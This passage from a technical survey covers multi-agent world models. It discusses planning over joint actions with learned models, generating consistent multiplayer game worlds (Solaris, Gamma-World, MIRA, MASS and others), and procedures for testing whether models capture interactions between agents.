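Here R is the largest possible reward per step, γ is the discount factor, ε_π measures how much the policies have changed since they collected the data, and εₜ is the models' error at step t of the rollout. Each εₜ depends on the situations the models' earlier predictions led to. A prediction that looks good at one step can therefore still be harmful if it leads to a situation the models predict badly.

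At each step of a rollout, the MAG method generates several possible continuations using the local models and the agents' current policies. A separate network, trained on the models' past errors, estimates the total error of each continuation. MAG keeps the first prediction from the continuation with the lowest estimated error, then repeats the process at the next step.

Wu and colleagues added MAG to MAMBA and compared the result with MAMBA alone on eight StarCraft tasks, with five runs each. With little real experience, MAG won more battles. On 2c_vs_64zg, MAG's estimated error was slightly higher than MAMBA's in the first two steps of a rollout, but its accumulated error was lower in longer rollouts. The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak because the network that guided MAG's choices also supplied the error estimates.

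MAG may also make the imagined world too predictable. If chance decides which robot enters a cell, both outcomes should appear in the rollouts. Always choosing the outcome with the lower estimated error may leave one out, and then the policies will not learn to handle it.

MA-JEPA deals with accumulating errors by comparing rollouts with recorded outcomes. During training, it feeds the joint predictor its own output for five steps, using the team's recorded actions, and checks the predictions at steps 2, 4 and 5. These checks cover only joint actions the team has already taken. MAG uses new joint actions from the current policies, but it has only estimated errors for them.

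### Policies that exploit the model's mistakes

Training makes the policies choose the actions that the model predicts will earn the most reward, even when a prediction is high only because the model is wrong. More joint actions mean more chances to find such an error. Suppose each agent has five actions, every joint action is really worth the same, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the model will overestimate its top-rated joint action by about 1.2 points with one agent, 2.0 with two agents (25 joint actions), and 3.1 with four agents (625 joint actions).

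These mistakes are likely when agents cooperate or collide, because such events are often rare in the data. If two robots have never tried to enter the same cell at once, the model may predict that both get in. The policies then learn to rush for the cell, and the real robots collide. Similarly, if a local model gives A a 0.5 chance of moving the crate, A may learn to push without waiting for help.

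Repeating the loop can correct mistakes like these. The robots try an action that the model wrongly predicts will work, the program records the failure, and the model learns from the new records. But this only works when the model is too optimistic. If it wrongly predicts that a joint push will fail, the robots learn not to push together, so the program never records the successful push that would correct the model. Something else has to lead the robots to try the joint action, such as added noise or a reward for exploring. If the program trains only on a fixed set of records, it can't correct either kind of mistake.

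Guzel (2026), in *The Era of Multi-Agent Imagined Experience*, argues that recorded demonstrations cover very little of what can happen when many agents meet, such as collisions and improvised coordination. The essay describes PROWL, a system from Odyssey, a company that builds world models. PROWL trains an agent to look for situations that the world model predicts badly, then adds them to the training data. Guzel gives no figures for how much this helps with interactions between agents. The essay also notes that almost all research on multi-agent world models concerns cooperation. Competition could lead policies to exploit the model's errors more, because a policy may learn to beat an imagined opponent with a move that works only in the model.

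### Searching over joint actions

A planner can also use the model to compare joint actions before the agents take one. MuZero, a single-agent program that mastered Go and chess, compares individual actions by tree search. From the current situation, it uses a learned model to predict the result of each action, then of each action that could follow, and mostly explores the branches that look best.

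With several agents, each branch of the search tree is a joint action, and there can be far too many to try. One StarCraft task has about 10⁴² joint actions. *Efficient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning by Planning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAZero, which samples a small set of joint actions from the agents' policies at each node. Its model keeps a separate latent state for each agent and connects the agents through an attention layer. For each sampled joint action, the model predicts the next latent states and the team's reward.

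The search then chooses which sampled joint action to examine further. Apart from a correction for the sampling, the score of joint action a is:

score(a) = A(a) + c × P(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to a)

A(a) estimates how much better a is than expected. P(a) is the probability the agents' policies assign to a, and c sets how strongly the search favours joint actions it has rarely visited.

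MuZero scores an action by averaging the values of everything its search has found beyond that action, but MAZero uses only the best of those values. Suppose one joint action leads to two possible follow-ups worth 10 and 0, and another leads to two worth 6 each. Averaging favours the second, 6 to 5. But if the model is right and the agents can choose the follow-up, the first is better because they can get 10. MAZero's model predicts a single outcome for each joint action, so the search doesn't need to average over random outcomes.

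This optimism also makes the search more vulnerable to model errors. If the estimated value of 10 is wrong, MAZero still favors that follow-up. Liu and colleagues reduce this risk by giving less weight to values found deeper in the tree, where more errors can accumulate.

The program also trains the agents' policies to imitate the joint actions that the search favored, with more weight on those that looked much better than expected. Each policy uses only its own agent's information, so the agents can later act without the central search.

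Liu and colleagues tested MAZero on eight StarCraft tasks, with ten runs each. For the same number of real steps, it won more battles than MAMBA and five model-free methods. Its advantage was especially clear on 2c_vs_64zg, which has only two agents but up to 70 actions for each. A single-agent style of model that did not separate the agents learned to win only the simplest task. Removing the optimistic values or the weighted imitation also worsened the results, though these tests used only three runs.

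It is less clear how much computation the search needs. Liu and colleagues found that MAZero reached good results in less computing time than MAMBA. Deihim and colleagues, however, say that it requires a lot of computation and scales badly with more agents or actions.

Sampling from the policies can also miss a good joint action. If each of two robots pushes with probability 0.04, a sample of ten joint actions has only about a 1.6% chance of including one in which both push. The search will therefore rarely evaluate a joint push, even if the model can predict its result accurately.

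*MALinZero* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2025) reduces the number of values the search has to learn by approximating the return of a joint action as the sum of one value for each agent's action. With ten agents and five actions each, the search estimates 50 values instead of 9,765,625. The paper reports faster learning and better final results than earlier planners and model-free methods in simple matrix games and two versions of the StarCraft benchmark.

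This sum leaves out the interaction effects. For example, a team might score one point if exactly one of two robots steps into a cell, and nothing if both or neither do. The best-fitting sum by squared error predicts 0.5 points for all four joint actions, so it does not help the search choose between them. Tang and colleagues partly address this by penalising the approximation more when it underestimates a good joint action than when it overestimates one. The approximation affects only which joint actions the search examines. A separate model predicts their outcomes, and that model can still represent the conflict between the robots.

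*MA-WAM* ranks joint plans with a world model instead of using tree search. A policy trained on a fixed dataset proposes eight sequences of joint actions, and the world model predicts the team reward for each. The agents take the first joint action of the sequence with the highest predicted reward, then plan again. Because the planner can choose only from the policy's proposals, it is less likely to pick joint actions whose reward the model overestimates.

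The planner improved the average return over the policy alone in 26 of 30 settings, which covered StarCraft, simulated robots and simple particle games. Part of that gain could have come from generating more proposals, so the researchers also tested picking one of the eight proposals at random. Choosing with the world model did better than choosing at random in 23 settings, and by 25.6% on average across all 30. This is good evidence that the model's predictions helped with decisions.

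The researchers also checked the predictions directly by comparing the model's reward ranking of recorded joint-action sequences with the real ranking. The average rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.81 for eight-step sequences and 0.65 for 16-step ones. These sequences began in different situations, which probably makes them easier to rank than eight proposals for the same situation. In five settings where the researchers could restart the simulator from the same state, the model's choices still came closer to the best proposal than random choices did.

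Scoring the eight proposals took 12.1 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor, but generating them one at a time brought the total to 474 milliseconds. Generating them together was four to six times faster. The planner also needs every agent's observation and chooses every agent's action, so unlike MAZero's policies, it cannot run separately on each agent.

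## Generating one shared world for several players

A planner can work with compact latent states, but people playing in a generated world each need a video from their own position, and the videos have to be consistent with each other. Suppose player A places a block in front of player B. The block has to appear in both views at the same moment, at the right angle and distance in each. If both players walk away and come back a minute later, the block still has to be there, even though no frame has shown it in the meantime.

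A video model can fail to generate one shared world even when every frame looks real. In *MIRA*, Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026) list some failures that become possible with several players. A model may attribute a change to the wrong player, ignore one player's actions, or mix up the effects of different players' actions.

Developers have tried two main designs. Some models generate all the players' views together, passing information between the views during generation. Others update an explicit shared state, such as a list of where everything is, and render each player's view from it.

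### Solaris: two views connected by attention

The simplest way to generate the players' views together is to combine their frames into one image and train an ordinary video model on the result. *Multiverse*, an early two-player racing model, works this way. Its developers collected a little over four hours of footage from Gran Turismo 4, at 48 by 64 pixels per player.

Solaris, the Minecraft model that Savva and colleagues trained on recordings of scripted bots, keeps the two players' views separate and connects them with attention. It is a diffusion transformer, which divides each view into patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token, and gradually removes noise from all the tokens. It generates both players' next frames in the same denoising process.

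Suppose again that A places a block while B watches. An action module applies A's action only to A's tokens and B's action only to B's tokens, using the same weights for both players. In a shared self-attention layer, each token can use information from every token in both views, so B's tokens can reflect the block A placed. The model has many such layers, so information passes between the views repeatedly before a frame is finished. Other parts of the model process each view separately, including one that refers back to each player's first frame.

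The shared layer needs a way to distinguish the players, because a patch in the top left corner of A's view has the same position label as one in the top left corner of B's. Savva and colleagues therefore give each player's tokens a learned identity embedding, which is a list of numbers specific to that player and is added to the tokens.

Two-player recordings are scarcer than single-player ones, so training moves from one player to two:

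1. Savva and colleagues started from Matrix-Game 2.0, an existing single-player model. They trained it on more than 2,000 hours of human Minecraft play so that it learned the full range of actions.
2. They added the shared attention and identity embeddings and trained the model on two-player recordings. At this stage, each frame could draw on later frames as well as earlier ones.
3. There are no later frames in live play, so they trained a version that uses only earlier ones. It attends directly to at most 24 frames, or 1.2 seconds of play.
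4. They trained this version on videos it had generated itself, with the model from stage 2 as its teacher, so that it learned to cope with its own mistakes.

In the last stage, the teacher works with a longer stretch of video than the student. A naive implementation needs memory proportional to the length of the video multiplied by the length of the student's window. Savva and colleagues make memory grow only with the length of the video by generating the video without storing the intermediate calculations, then recomputing the final denoising step for all frames in parallel.

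To test the model, the researchers had a vision-language model answer a question about each generated video, such as whether the watching player can see a finished structure. The table shows the percentage of correct videos.

| Test | Combined frames | Solaris without stage 1 | Solaris |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player moves while the other watches | 77.1 | 69.3 | 68.2 |
| One player turns away and back | 53.1 | 29.2 | 62.5 |
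| Both players turn away and back | 37.5 | 18.8 | 37.5 |
| One player builds while the other watches | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| Both turn, to the same side or to opposite sides | 49.5 | 49.5 | 71.4 |

The building test is the clearest check that one player's action changes the other's view. Solaris was the only version to pass it in any videos, and it failed in about four out of five. In the last test, the two views should look alike only when the players turn to the same side. The other two versions scored about the same as they would by always giving the same answer, if the players turned to the same side half the time.

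Solaris did no better than combined frames when both players looked away. Savva and colleagues acknowledge that it has no persistent memory. When the players lose sight of each other, the model loses track of what they share, and their worlds begin to diverge. In their survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) also count persistent state among the less established abilities of learned game worlds.

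Better image quality did not always come with better responses to actions. One variant of stage 4 had worse image quality but scored 78.6% on movement, 72.9% when one player turned away, and 49.0% when both did. It was weaker at building, scoring 15.6%. Savva and colleagues chose the version with better image quality.

### Gamma-World: interchangeable players and hub tokens

Solaris learns one identity embedding for each of its two players, so it has none for a third. Its attention also requires much more compute as players are added, because every token in every view can attend to every other token. *Gamma-World* changes both the identity embeddings and the attention.

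Video transformers often mark a token's position by rotating its numbers through certain angles. *Gamma-World* uses some of these angles to mark the player. If the labels were simply 1, 2, 3 and 4, players 1 and 4 would be three times as far apart as players 1 and 2, and the model might treat them differently for no good reason. The labels are instead the corners of a regular simplex, a shape whose corners are all equally far apart. With four labels, it is a tetrahedron. For V labels at distance 1 from the centre, the squared distance between any two is:

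2V / (V − 1)

For each training example, the program picks two of the four corners at random and assigns them to the two players. The model therefore trains on every label and cannot learn behavior specific to one of them. After training, it can run with up to four players without new parameters. The number of players is still limited because the 16 angles reserved for the label allow at most 17 equally distant corners, and the model has trained with only four of them.

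To reduce the cost, the model adds eight hub tokens to each latent frame. A player's tokens attend to that player's own view and to the hub, and the hub tokens attend to everything. Information about A's block therefore travels from A's view to the hub and then to B's view. With P players, L tokens per view and K hub tokens, the number of token pairs that an attention layer compares within one frame is:

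full attention: (P × L)²

hub attention: P × L × (L + K) + K × (P × L + K)

The first expression grows with the square of the number of players, and the second grows almost exactly in proportion to it. For example, with 600 tokens per view and eight hub tokens:

| Players | Pairs with full attention | Pairs with hub tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44 million | 0.74 million |
| 4 | 5.76 million | 1.48 million |
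| 8 | 23.04 million | 2.96 million |

Hub tokens achieved this saving with little loss of image quality. Compared with full attention, they improved the Fréchet video distance (FVD), a statistical measure of how much generated videos differ from real ones, from 228.5 to 223.4, but slightly worsened the equivalent measure for single images, from 29.6 to 30.2. In two-player Minecraft, eight tokens per latent frame seem to carry as much useful information between the views as full attention does. However, attention reaches back only 24 latent frames (93 frames of video), so the hub is not a permanent memory.

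*Gamma-World* reports lower FVD than Solaris on all five types of test, including 264.5 against 448.6 for building. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the new attention design, because the two models started from different pretrained video models. FVD also measures only how realistic the videos look as a group, not whether the block is where A put it. The evidence that the model can run with four players after training on two is mainly example videos.

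MultiWorld, another model from 2026, covers several camera views of cooperative games and of robots handling objects. *WorldCast* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that MultiWorld encodes the latest frames from all views into one shared state and conditions each view on it. Because this state comes from recent frames, it may lose an object that has left every camera's view.

### MIRA: four cars and a ball

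Rocket League is a harder test of simultaneous actions than most of these games, because cars and a ball collide at high speed. MIRA takes the actions of all four players and generates all four views. It first compresses a short clip of each view into a stack of latent frames. A 5-billion-parameter diffusion model then predicts the next latent frame ten times a second from the recent ones and the players' actions, and a decoder turns each prediction into two video frames for each player. The system runs in real time on one data-centre graphics processor.

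Hu and colleagues found that image quality held steady for five minutes, the longest period they measured, and saw rollouts continue for hours without collapsing. In one example, the match clock in the generated frames correctly counted down eight seconds. But stable image quality does not show that the ball bounced correctly after a collision.

They also found that multiplayer models predicted much better than single-player versions, which receive only one player's view and actions. The single-player models may do worse because they have to average over what the other cars might do. But the multiplayer models received both the other players' views and their actions, so the comparison does not show how much the actions contributed. Starting from a single-player model helped, as it did with Solaris.

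MIRA produced plausible frames early in training and spent most of the remaining time learning the consequences of actions. A developer who stops training when the frames look right may therefore get a model that responds badly to players' actions.

### MASS: updating records and drawing views

*MASS* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one network, the Logic Engine, to predict how the world changes and another, the Rendering Engine, to draw what each player sees. The name stands for "multiplayer world models with authoritative shared state", where "authoritative" means that every player's view follows the same version of the state, even if that version is wrong.

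For each game, a person writes a schema that lists the kinds of object, the fields for each kind and the number of objects. The largest Snake world has 1,024 snakes on a 512 by 512 grid. Its state consists of 5,121 typed records: one for the clock, one for each snake, and 4,096 for food, each covering 8 by 8 cells. A snake's record lists the cells it occupies, its heading, and whether it is alive. The schema contains no rules about movement, growth or death, so the Logic Engine has to learn them from recorded games.

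The Logic Engine is a small transformer that updates each record separately:

P(s′ | s, a, e) ≈ P(r₁′ | r₁, c₁, a₁, e₁) × … × P(r_K′ | r_K, c_K, a_K, e_K)

Here rᵢ is record i, and aᵢ is the action of the player it belongs to, if there is one. The program supplies e, the chance events, such as where new food appears. The remaining input, cᵢ, is a window of nearby cells, and objects can affect each other only through it. In Snake, the window covers 9 by 9 cells around the snake's head and shows food, bodies, other heads, and the next action of each snake whose head is in view. If two snakes are about to enter the same cell, each snake's window contains the other's head and next move, so the model can learn that they collide.

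This factored model chooses its inputs by a fixed distance rule, so it misses direct effects between distant objects. A developer can widen the inputs for a particular game. In the Pac-Man version, each group of pellets also receives a list of up to 64 characters in or next to its area. The model predicts each snake's record separately, so when chance decides which of two snakes wins a cell, both predictions must use the result of the same draw.

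As the network fills in each field, the program allows only legal values. For example, a heading must be one of the allowed directions, and a snake's body cannot list the same cell twice. Once all the records are complete, the program combines them into the next state, which becomes the input for the next step.

To draw a player's view, the program works out which objects are in it and writes them into a grid. The Rendering Engine turns this grid into a picture without using any earlier frames. Predicting the world therefore takes the same amount of computation however many players are watching. In a test with 1,024 snakes, drawing one view took 190 milliseconds and drawing 1,024 views took 842 milliseconds.

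### The matched Snake comparison

Cai and colleagues compared MASS with four other models trained on the same recordings of Snake. The tests had two players on a 48-by-48 grid. At this size, the Logic Engine reads the complete state and all the players' actions as one sequence and outputs the complete next state, so it does not need neighbourhood windows.

The first of the other models predicted each player's video separately, and the second predicted both videos from a shared visual latent state. The third was MultiWorld, retrained on Snake. The fourth kept an explicit shared state but stored it as a dense grid instead of as records. Every model started from the same situation and received the same recorded actions for 128 steps. A separate program then converted each generated frame into a grid of snakes and food and compared that grid with the real game.

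| Measure | MASS | Separate videos | Shared visual latent | MultiWorld | Dense grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State recovery (higher is better) | 0.764 | 0.128 | 0.083 | 0.067 | 0.000 |
| Event F1 (higher is better) | 0.552 | 0.542 | 0.528 | 0.065 | 0.007 |
| Disagreement between views (lower is better) | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.051 |

State recovery measures how well the positions of snakes and food in the frames match the real game. MASS scored about six times as high as the best video model, which is strong evidence that records preserve this kind of world better than recent frames do.

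Event F1 is the reported measure closest to interaction accuracy. It measures whether changes such as eating, growing, and objects entering or leaving the view happen at the right place and time, and penalises both missed and invented events. MASS led the separate video models by only 0.01, which is not evidence of a real difference given eight test episodes and no reported margin of error. Event F1 also mixes interactions with ordinary movement. This may explain why the separate models still scored well even though their videos kept little besides the player's own snake. None of the measures isolates the steps in which one snake's action changed the result of another's.

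Cai and colleagues also checked the predicted records directly, in 24 episodes with two, four or eight players. MASS placed 99.1% of the snakes' heads correctly after one step and 72.3% after 128 steps. But it predicted the whole state exactly in only 10 of the 24 one-step tests (41.7%). They attribute the mistakes to several pieces of food changing in the same step in eight-player games. That can't be the full explanation, because 14 tests failed and only eight had eight players.

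### A thousand players for ten thousand steps

MASS also ran a world with 1,024 players for 10,000 steps. This shows that the design scales and that the records stay usable as inputs, but the result doesn't include accuracy figures for the full run.

The large model was accurate over short periods. Cai and colleagues started from three points in recorded games, predicted up to eight steps ahead, and compared the predicted objects in one player's view with the real ones. When the model received all the players' actions and the positions of new food, the objects matched perfectly every time. When it received only that player's action, assumed that everyone else did nothing, and had no information about new food, agreement fell to 0.815 after one step and 0.429 after eight. Part of this drop comes from the missing food information, but the experiment shows how quickly a prediction can go wrong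 without the other players' actions. The player's own snake was still in the right place, so a game could use such predictions to cover a brief network failure.

The predicted world drifted away from the real one over longer periods. Cai and colleagues drew the predicted and real states in the same style and had a vision-language model rate from 0 to 100 how well they matched.

| Game | After 1 step | After 100 | After 300 | After 600 |
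|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | 100.0 | 91.2 | 33.8 | 1.2 |
| Crate Pusher | 78.1 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 16.9 |

Predictions failed sooner for Crate Pusher than for Snake, and Cai and colleagues think this is because Crate Pusher has more interactions. The Snake score was almost zero by step 600, so there is little reason to think that the 10,000-step run still matched the real game.

Small Snake worlds ran for 4,096 steps without player input or new food. The model never lost a snake or produced an illegal record, but after about 300 different states it began to repeat earlier ones.

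### Which parts of the state are learned

Three other systems combine a shared state with learned rendering, but they learn different parts of that state. *MultiGen* (Po, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates the shooting game Doom, *WorldCast* (Ye and colleagues) generates Counter-Strike 2, and *Agora-1* (Cameron, 2026) presents the company Odyssey's model of the shooting game GoldenEye.

| System | Supplied | Learned | How the system handles hits or collisions |
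|---|---|---|---|
| MASS | The schema and chance events such as new food | Every other change to the records | The Logic Engine predicts collisions and deaths |
| MultiGen | A fixed map and the players' starting positions | Each player's movement and turning | The movement model does not predict deaths |
| WorldCast | Starting frames and positions, plus each player's controls, facing direction and weapon | Position and depth, estimated from the generated video | No component decides hits, damage or deaths |
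| Agora-1 | Variables taken from the game's internal state, including health and position | How these variables change | The state model learns them from the game's data |

In MultiGen, a person can draw the map before play begins. Each player has a separate copy of the video model, which receives the distance to the walls in view and the positions of any visible opponents. After the model generates a frame, a small network predicts how far the player has moved and turned. It uses the player's own action and features of the new frame, so another player can affect the movement only by appearing in that frame. The system removes a player's position from the shared state when they die and adds a new one when they return.

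Po and colleagues tested whether opponents appeared in the frames where they should. MultiGen was right 75.38% of the time, compared with 65.31% for a model that generated both views as a split screen. MultiGen still left out about a third of the opponents who should have been visible. These errors arose when the video model turned the list of players' positions into pictures. The positions themselves did not disagree, because each view drew on the same list.

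WorldCast works in the opposite order from MASS. Each player's computer generates a second of video, then a learned state model estimates from that video where the player has ended up. The computers exchange these estimates and use them to draw the other players in the next second. They also share generated frames, so that a wall one player has already seen looks the same when another player gets there. Each added player requires another graphics processor but does not make the video model's task larger.

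When Ye and colleagues supplied the true positions, WorldCast drew 81.7% of visible players in the right place in a typical view, compared with 5.6% for a version of Solaris retrained on the same data. WorldCast marks each opponent exactly where they should appear in the picture, while the retrained Solaris received the positions without that link to the image, so the gap does not show that generating views separately is better. In a shorter training run, removing the link from WorldCast lowered its score from 76.3% to 9.3%.

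The estimated positions also drifted, with a typical error of 2.64 times the width of a player's body after 50 to 60 seconds. Sharing frames only partly helped the views agree about the scenery. More than 30 seconds into a round, two players' views agreed on depth in 20.6% of pixels when the system had the true positions, compared with 36.5% in real recordings.

The design has another weakness when actions conflict. Suppose A and B try to walk through a narrow doorway from opposite sides within the same second. Each computer generates its own player's video before it receives the other player's new position, so both videos may show a successful crossing. The computers then exchange positions and both record a result that the real game would not allow.

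Agora-1 most resembles MASS, since one learned model updates the shared state and another draws it. Up to four people can play together in real time. Cameron calls the state model "relatively simple" and gives no accuracy figures, so the two systems cannot yet be compared on how well they predict interactions.

### What a shared state guarantees

If the renderer draws every view from the same state, a block can exist for A and be missing for B only if the renderer makes a mistake. The block also stays in place when nobody is looking, as long as the transition model keeps it there. A video model has to learn both properties, and Solaris shows how hard that is.

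But players can share a state that is wrong. If the transition model lets two players into a cell that only one can occupy, both see the same impossible result. The dense grid in the Snake comparison is an extreme case. Its views disagreed on only 5% of the objects, yet none of the real game's state could be recovered from them.

A hand-written schema also limits what can interact. MultiGen's map is fixed, so a player can't blow a hole in a wall and have it persist for everyone. The map also omits textures and small objects, which may look different when a player returns. MASS can learn what happens when snakes collide, but adding ice that melts when a snake crosses it would require adding a record for the ice and retraining the model. A joint video model needs no schema and can learn any interaction that its recordings show often enough, but it may lose the result as soon as every player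 looks away.

The two designs also need different data. Solaris and Gamma-World learn from synchronised videos and actions, while MASS and Agora-1 also need the game's internal state. WorldCast needs recorded positions and a 3D map during training, but not while it runs. Such records are easy to get from a game the developer controls, but much harder to get from a street or a kitchen. MASS has so far been limited to simple games such as Snake and Pac-Man, and Cai and colleagues leave 3D environments to future work.

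An explicit state makes mistakes easier to trace. When Cai and colleagues gave the Snake renderer the true state, its ratings stayed between 63.8 and 75.0 up to step 1,200. The predicted states were almost worthless by step 600, so the transition model caused most of the long-term failure. With Solaris, if a building is missing from B's view, it is much harder to tell whether the model failed to predict the building or to draw it.

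## Testing whether the model has learned the interactions

Choosing between models by average error can favor one that has learned no interactions. If agents interact in 2% of recorded transitions, a model that gets every interaction wrong and everything else right has an error rate of 2%. A model that makes mistakes at random in 3% of transitions has a higher error rate, even though it predicts 97% of the interactions correctly.

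A model can also get a low average error by predicting that nothing happens. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *SCRATCHWORLD*, measured this in single-actor worlds made from programs in the visual programming language Scratch. In one example, a player presses a key, and a basket moves and catches an apple. This changes 6 of the 496 values in the program's state, so a copy of the old state is 98.8% correct as a prediction. Lin and Zhang therefore counted only the values that changed and gave credit only for the correct new value, which meant that copying scored zero. Seven large language models scored at most 30.0% on synthetic programs and zero on real projects. When they could also read the program's code, the best reached 55.4%.

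When there are several agents, scoring a model only on what changes is not enough to test whether it has learned their interactions. A robot crossing an empty room changes its own position at every step, so a model could score well by predicting such movements and still be wrong whenever two robots push a crate.

### Four runs from one state

In a simulator, a researcher can place two robots beside a crate that both must push to move, save the state, and run all four combinations of pushing and standing still from that state. The researcher then gives the model the same state and joint actions, and compares the real and predicted interaction contrasts (both − only A − only B + neither). The table shows this comparison for two invented models, one that misses the synergy and one that adds 0.2 to every prediction.

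| Who pushes | Cells the crate really moves | Model that misses the synergy | Model that adds 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Only A | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Only B | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Interaction contrast | +1 | 0 | +1 |

The model that misses the synergy is right in three of the four cases. On recorded data its error rate would be only 0.16% if the robots push together in 16 of 10,000 visits, as in the earlier example. The other model is wrong by the same amount in all four cases, so the errors cancel and its contrast is correct. A tester therefore needs to report both the individual errors and the contrast.

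A model that ignores B's action always has a contrast of zero, because it makes the same prediction for "both" as for "only A", and the same for "only B" as for "neither". This model passes the test in any state where the robots do not interact, so the test has to include states where they interact.

If chance affects the outcome, the researcher has to average each case over many runs. For a yes-or-no outcome, 100 runs per case give the contrast a standard error of at most 0.1. The reset also has to restore everything that affects the outcome, including things cameras don't show. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls this the same-world constraint. For example, changing the direction of a robot's grasp should change how the object moves, but not its mass or friction.

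### A test procedure

1. Save states of three kinds: some where the agents' actions should help each other, some where they should conflict, and some where they should have no effect on each other.

2. From each state, run every pair of actions in the simulator and in the model. With five actions per robot, this takes 25 runs and gives 16 contrasts measured against standing still. In larger teams, run all the combinations only for agents that can affect the same object.

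3. Compare the real and predicted contrasts, including their signs. A model that predicts synergy where there is a conflict may lead a planner to choose the very action it should avoid.

4. Leave some combinations of familiar actions out of the training data and test them separately. For example, train on robots 1 and 2 pushing together and on robots 2 and 3 pushing together, then test robots 1 and 3.

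5. Replace B's action with another one while keeping the state and A's action the same. Check that the prediction for A and the crate changes when the real outcome does, and otherwise stays the same.

6. Score interaction events separately, counting both the events that the model missed and those that it invented.

7. Repeat the comparison over rollouts of, say, 5 and 20 steps. Use the same later actions in the simulator and the model, so that a difference in the agents' policies does not look like an error in the dynamics.

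In step 4, the training data must contain enough evidence to predict the missing combinations. If no record shows any two robots pushing together, a rule that the crate never moves fits the data as well as the true rule does, so a wrong prediction would show a gap in the data rather than a fault in the model. Nam and colleagues built AnyGoal from unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts, and checked that, for each part, at least 95% of the test examples fell within the normal limits of the training data.

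Step 5 needs two scores, the share of real changes that the model detects and the share of false alarms. Suppose a tester replaces B's action in 1,000 steps, and this changes the real outcome in 20 of them. A model that ignores B never predicts a change, so it is right in 980 steps, or 98%. Another model predicts a change in 15 of those 20 steps, but also in 49 of the others. It is right in only 94.6% of steps, although it detects 75% of the real changes and the first model detects none. Some tests can provide only one of the two scores. DIMA's test of action order, for example, could reveal only false alarms.

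Longer rollouts test whether the model preserves the result of an interaction. Lin and Zhang found that over 20 actions, accuracy on hidden variables fell about twice as fast as accuracy on the whole state. In an environment with several agents, a hidden variable might be whether an agent has unlocked a door that is now out of sight.

### When nobody can reset the environment

Real robots and roads never return to exactly the same state, so records of them never include the outcomes of two different actions from the same state under the same chance events. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that this limits what can be learned from the records. Even a model that predicts recorded transitions perfectly therefore does not establish what another action would have done on a particular occasion.

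In a simple example from *WhatIf* (2026), the outcome depends on a random number, U, which is as likely to be positive as negative. In one model, both actions lead to U. In the other, one action leads to U and the other to −U. Each action produces the same outcomes with the same probabilities in both models, so records of separate trials cannot distinguish the models. But switching actions in any one trial would have left the outcome unchanged in the first model and reversed its sign in the second.

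A researcher can still measure the average interaction contrast, which requires only the average outcome of each joint action. The most reliable way is to choose the joint action at random each time the robots reach the crate, so that slight differences in the starting state don't consistently favour one joint action. Suppose each of the four joint actions is tried 100 times. The crate moves in 70 trials when both robots push, 2 when only A pushes, 3 when only B pushes, and 0 when neither pushes. The contrast is 0.70 − 0.02 − 0.03 + 0 = 0.65, with a standard error of about 0.05. The researcher can then give the model the starting observation and joint action from each trial, and compute the contrast from its predictions in the same way.

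If the researcher can't choose the actions, the next best option is to compare recorded encounters that began in similar states. This comparison gives weaker evidence, because the robots may have pushed together only when the crate looked light. The researcher should at least report the errors separately for each joint action, with the number of encounters used to calculate each one.

Both papers estimate what would have happened by adding the model's predicted change to the observed outcome. This may give a better estimate for one occasion, but it can't test the model, because the change comes from the model.

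### Ranking joint plans from one state

*MA-WAM*, the planner that ranks joint plans with a world model, includes a similar test outside video. For each of five tasks, the researchers saved 64 simulator states and had the policy propose eight sequences of joint actions from each state. They restored the saved state before running each sequence for eight steps. To check that the state was restored correctly, they reran the same sequence and confirmed that it earned exactly the same reward.

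The model put pairs of sequences in the right order 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On recorded sequences that began in different states, it was right 82% of the time. It picked the best of the eight sequences from the same state in 27.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance. However, in a task where four agents control one simulated robot, it did no better than chance at picking the best sequence.

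These results suggest that much of a model's apparent skill at judging joint actions can come from recognising which starting states are promising. But the two accuracy figures cover different sets of tasks, so the starting states may not explain the whole drop. The test also scores each sequence by its total reward and uses only sequences that the policy proposed. Running every combination of the agents' first actions from the same states would show more directly which interactions the model gets wrong.

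The researchers could not restore StarCraft battles exactly, so they relied on recorded sequences and on the comparison with random choice. The typical error in the predicted StarCraft observations also grew quickly, more than tripling between steps 8 and 16.

### How MultiWorldBench scores a shared world

Many video models do not output a list of objects and positions, so testers have to judge the outcome from the video itself. For *MultiWorldBench*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 495 two-player Minecraft cases that test ten capabilities. They tested Gamma-World, two-player Solaris and a single-player variant of Solaris, and scored recordings from the game engine for reference.

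Control isolation measures whether one player's action wrongly changes the other player's movement. In 180 cases, one player repeats the same command while the other stands idle, does the same thing or does something else. A program estimates the camera's path from the video and measures how far that path strays from the one in the reference runs. If the average distance between the two paths is a quarter of the path length, the score is 75. Each case's score is the lowest across both players, both kinds of motion (moving and turning) and all the partner's actions. A player who barely moves when told to scores zero, so a model can't do well by generating a frozen picture.

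State synchronisation measures whether a change appears correctly in both views. In 120 cases, one or both players place or destroy a block at a marked spot. A vision-language model judges whether the action succeeded, whether both views show the expected number of changed blocks, and whether the change is in the right place. For placement, it also judges the material. Each correct answer earns an equal share of the points.

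The persistence test has stricter scoring. In each of 50 cases, the first player places or destroys a block, and the second player later returns to the spot. A case passes only if the change appears in the first player's view after the action and in the second player's view when they return.

Of the tests, concurrent placement comes closest to a conflict between simultaneous actions. In 30 cases, the players try to place blocks of different materials in the same spot at the same time. Either player's block may end up in the spot, but the two views must agree on the number and material of the blocks, and must show one or two blocks made of the supplied materials. A case passes if both conditions hold at two or more of three checkpoints.

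| Capability | Cases | Game engine | Gamma-World | Two-player Solaris | Single-player Solaris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control isolation | 180 | 93.89 | 48.35 | 40.79 | 41.01 |
| Same response to the same command for both players | 180 | 96.20 | 65.76 | 40.07 | 42.55 |
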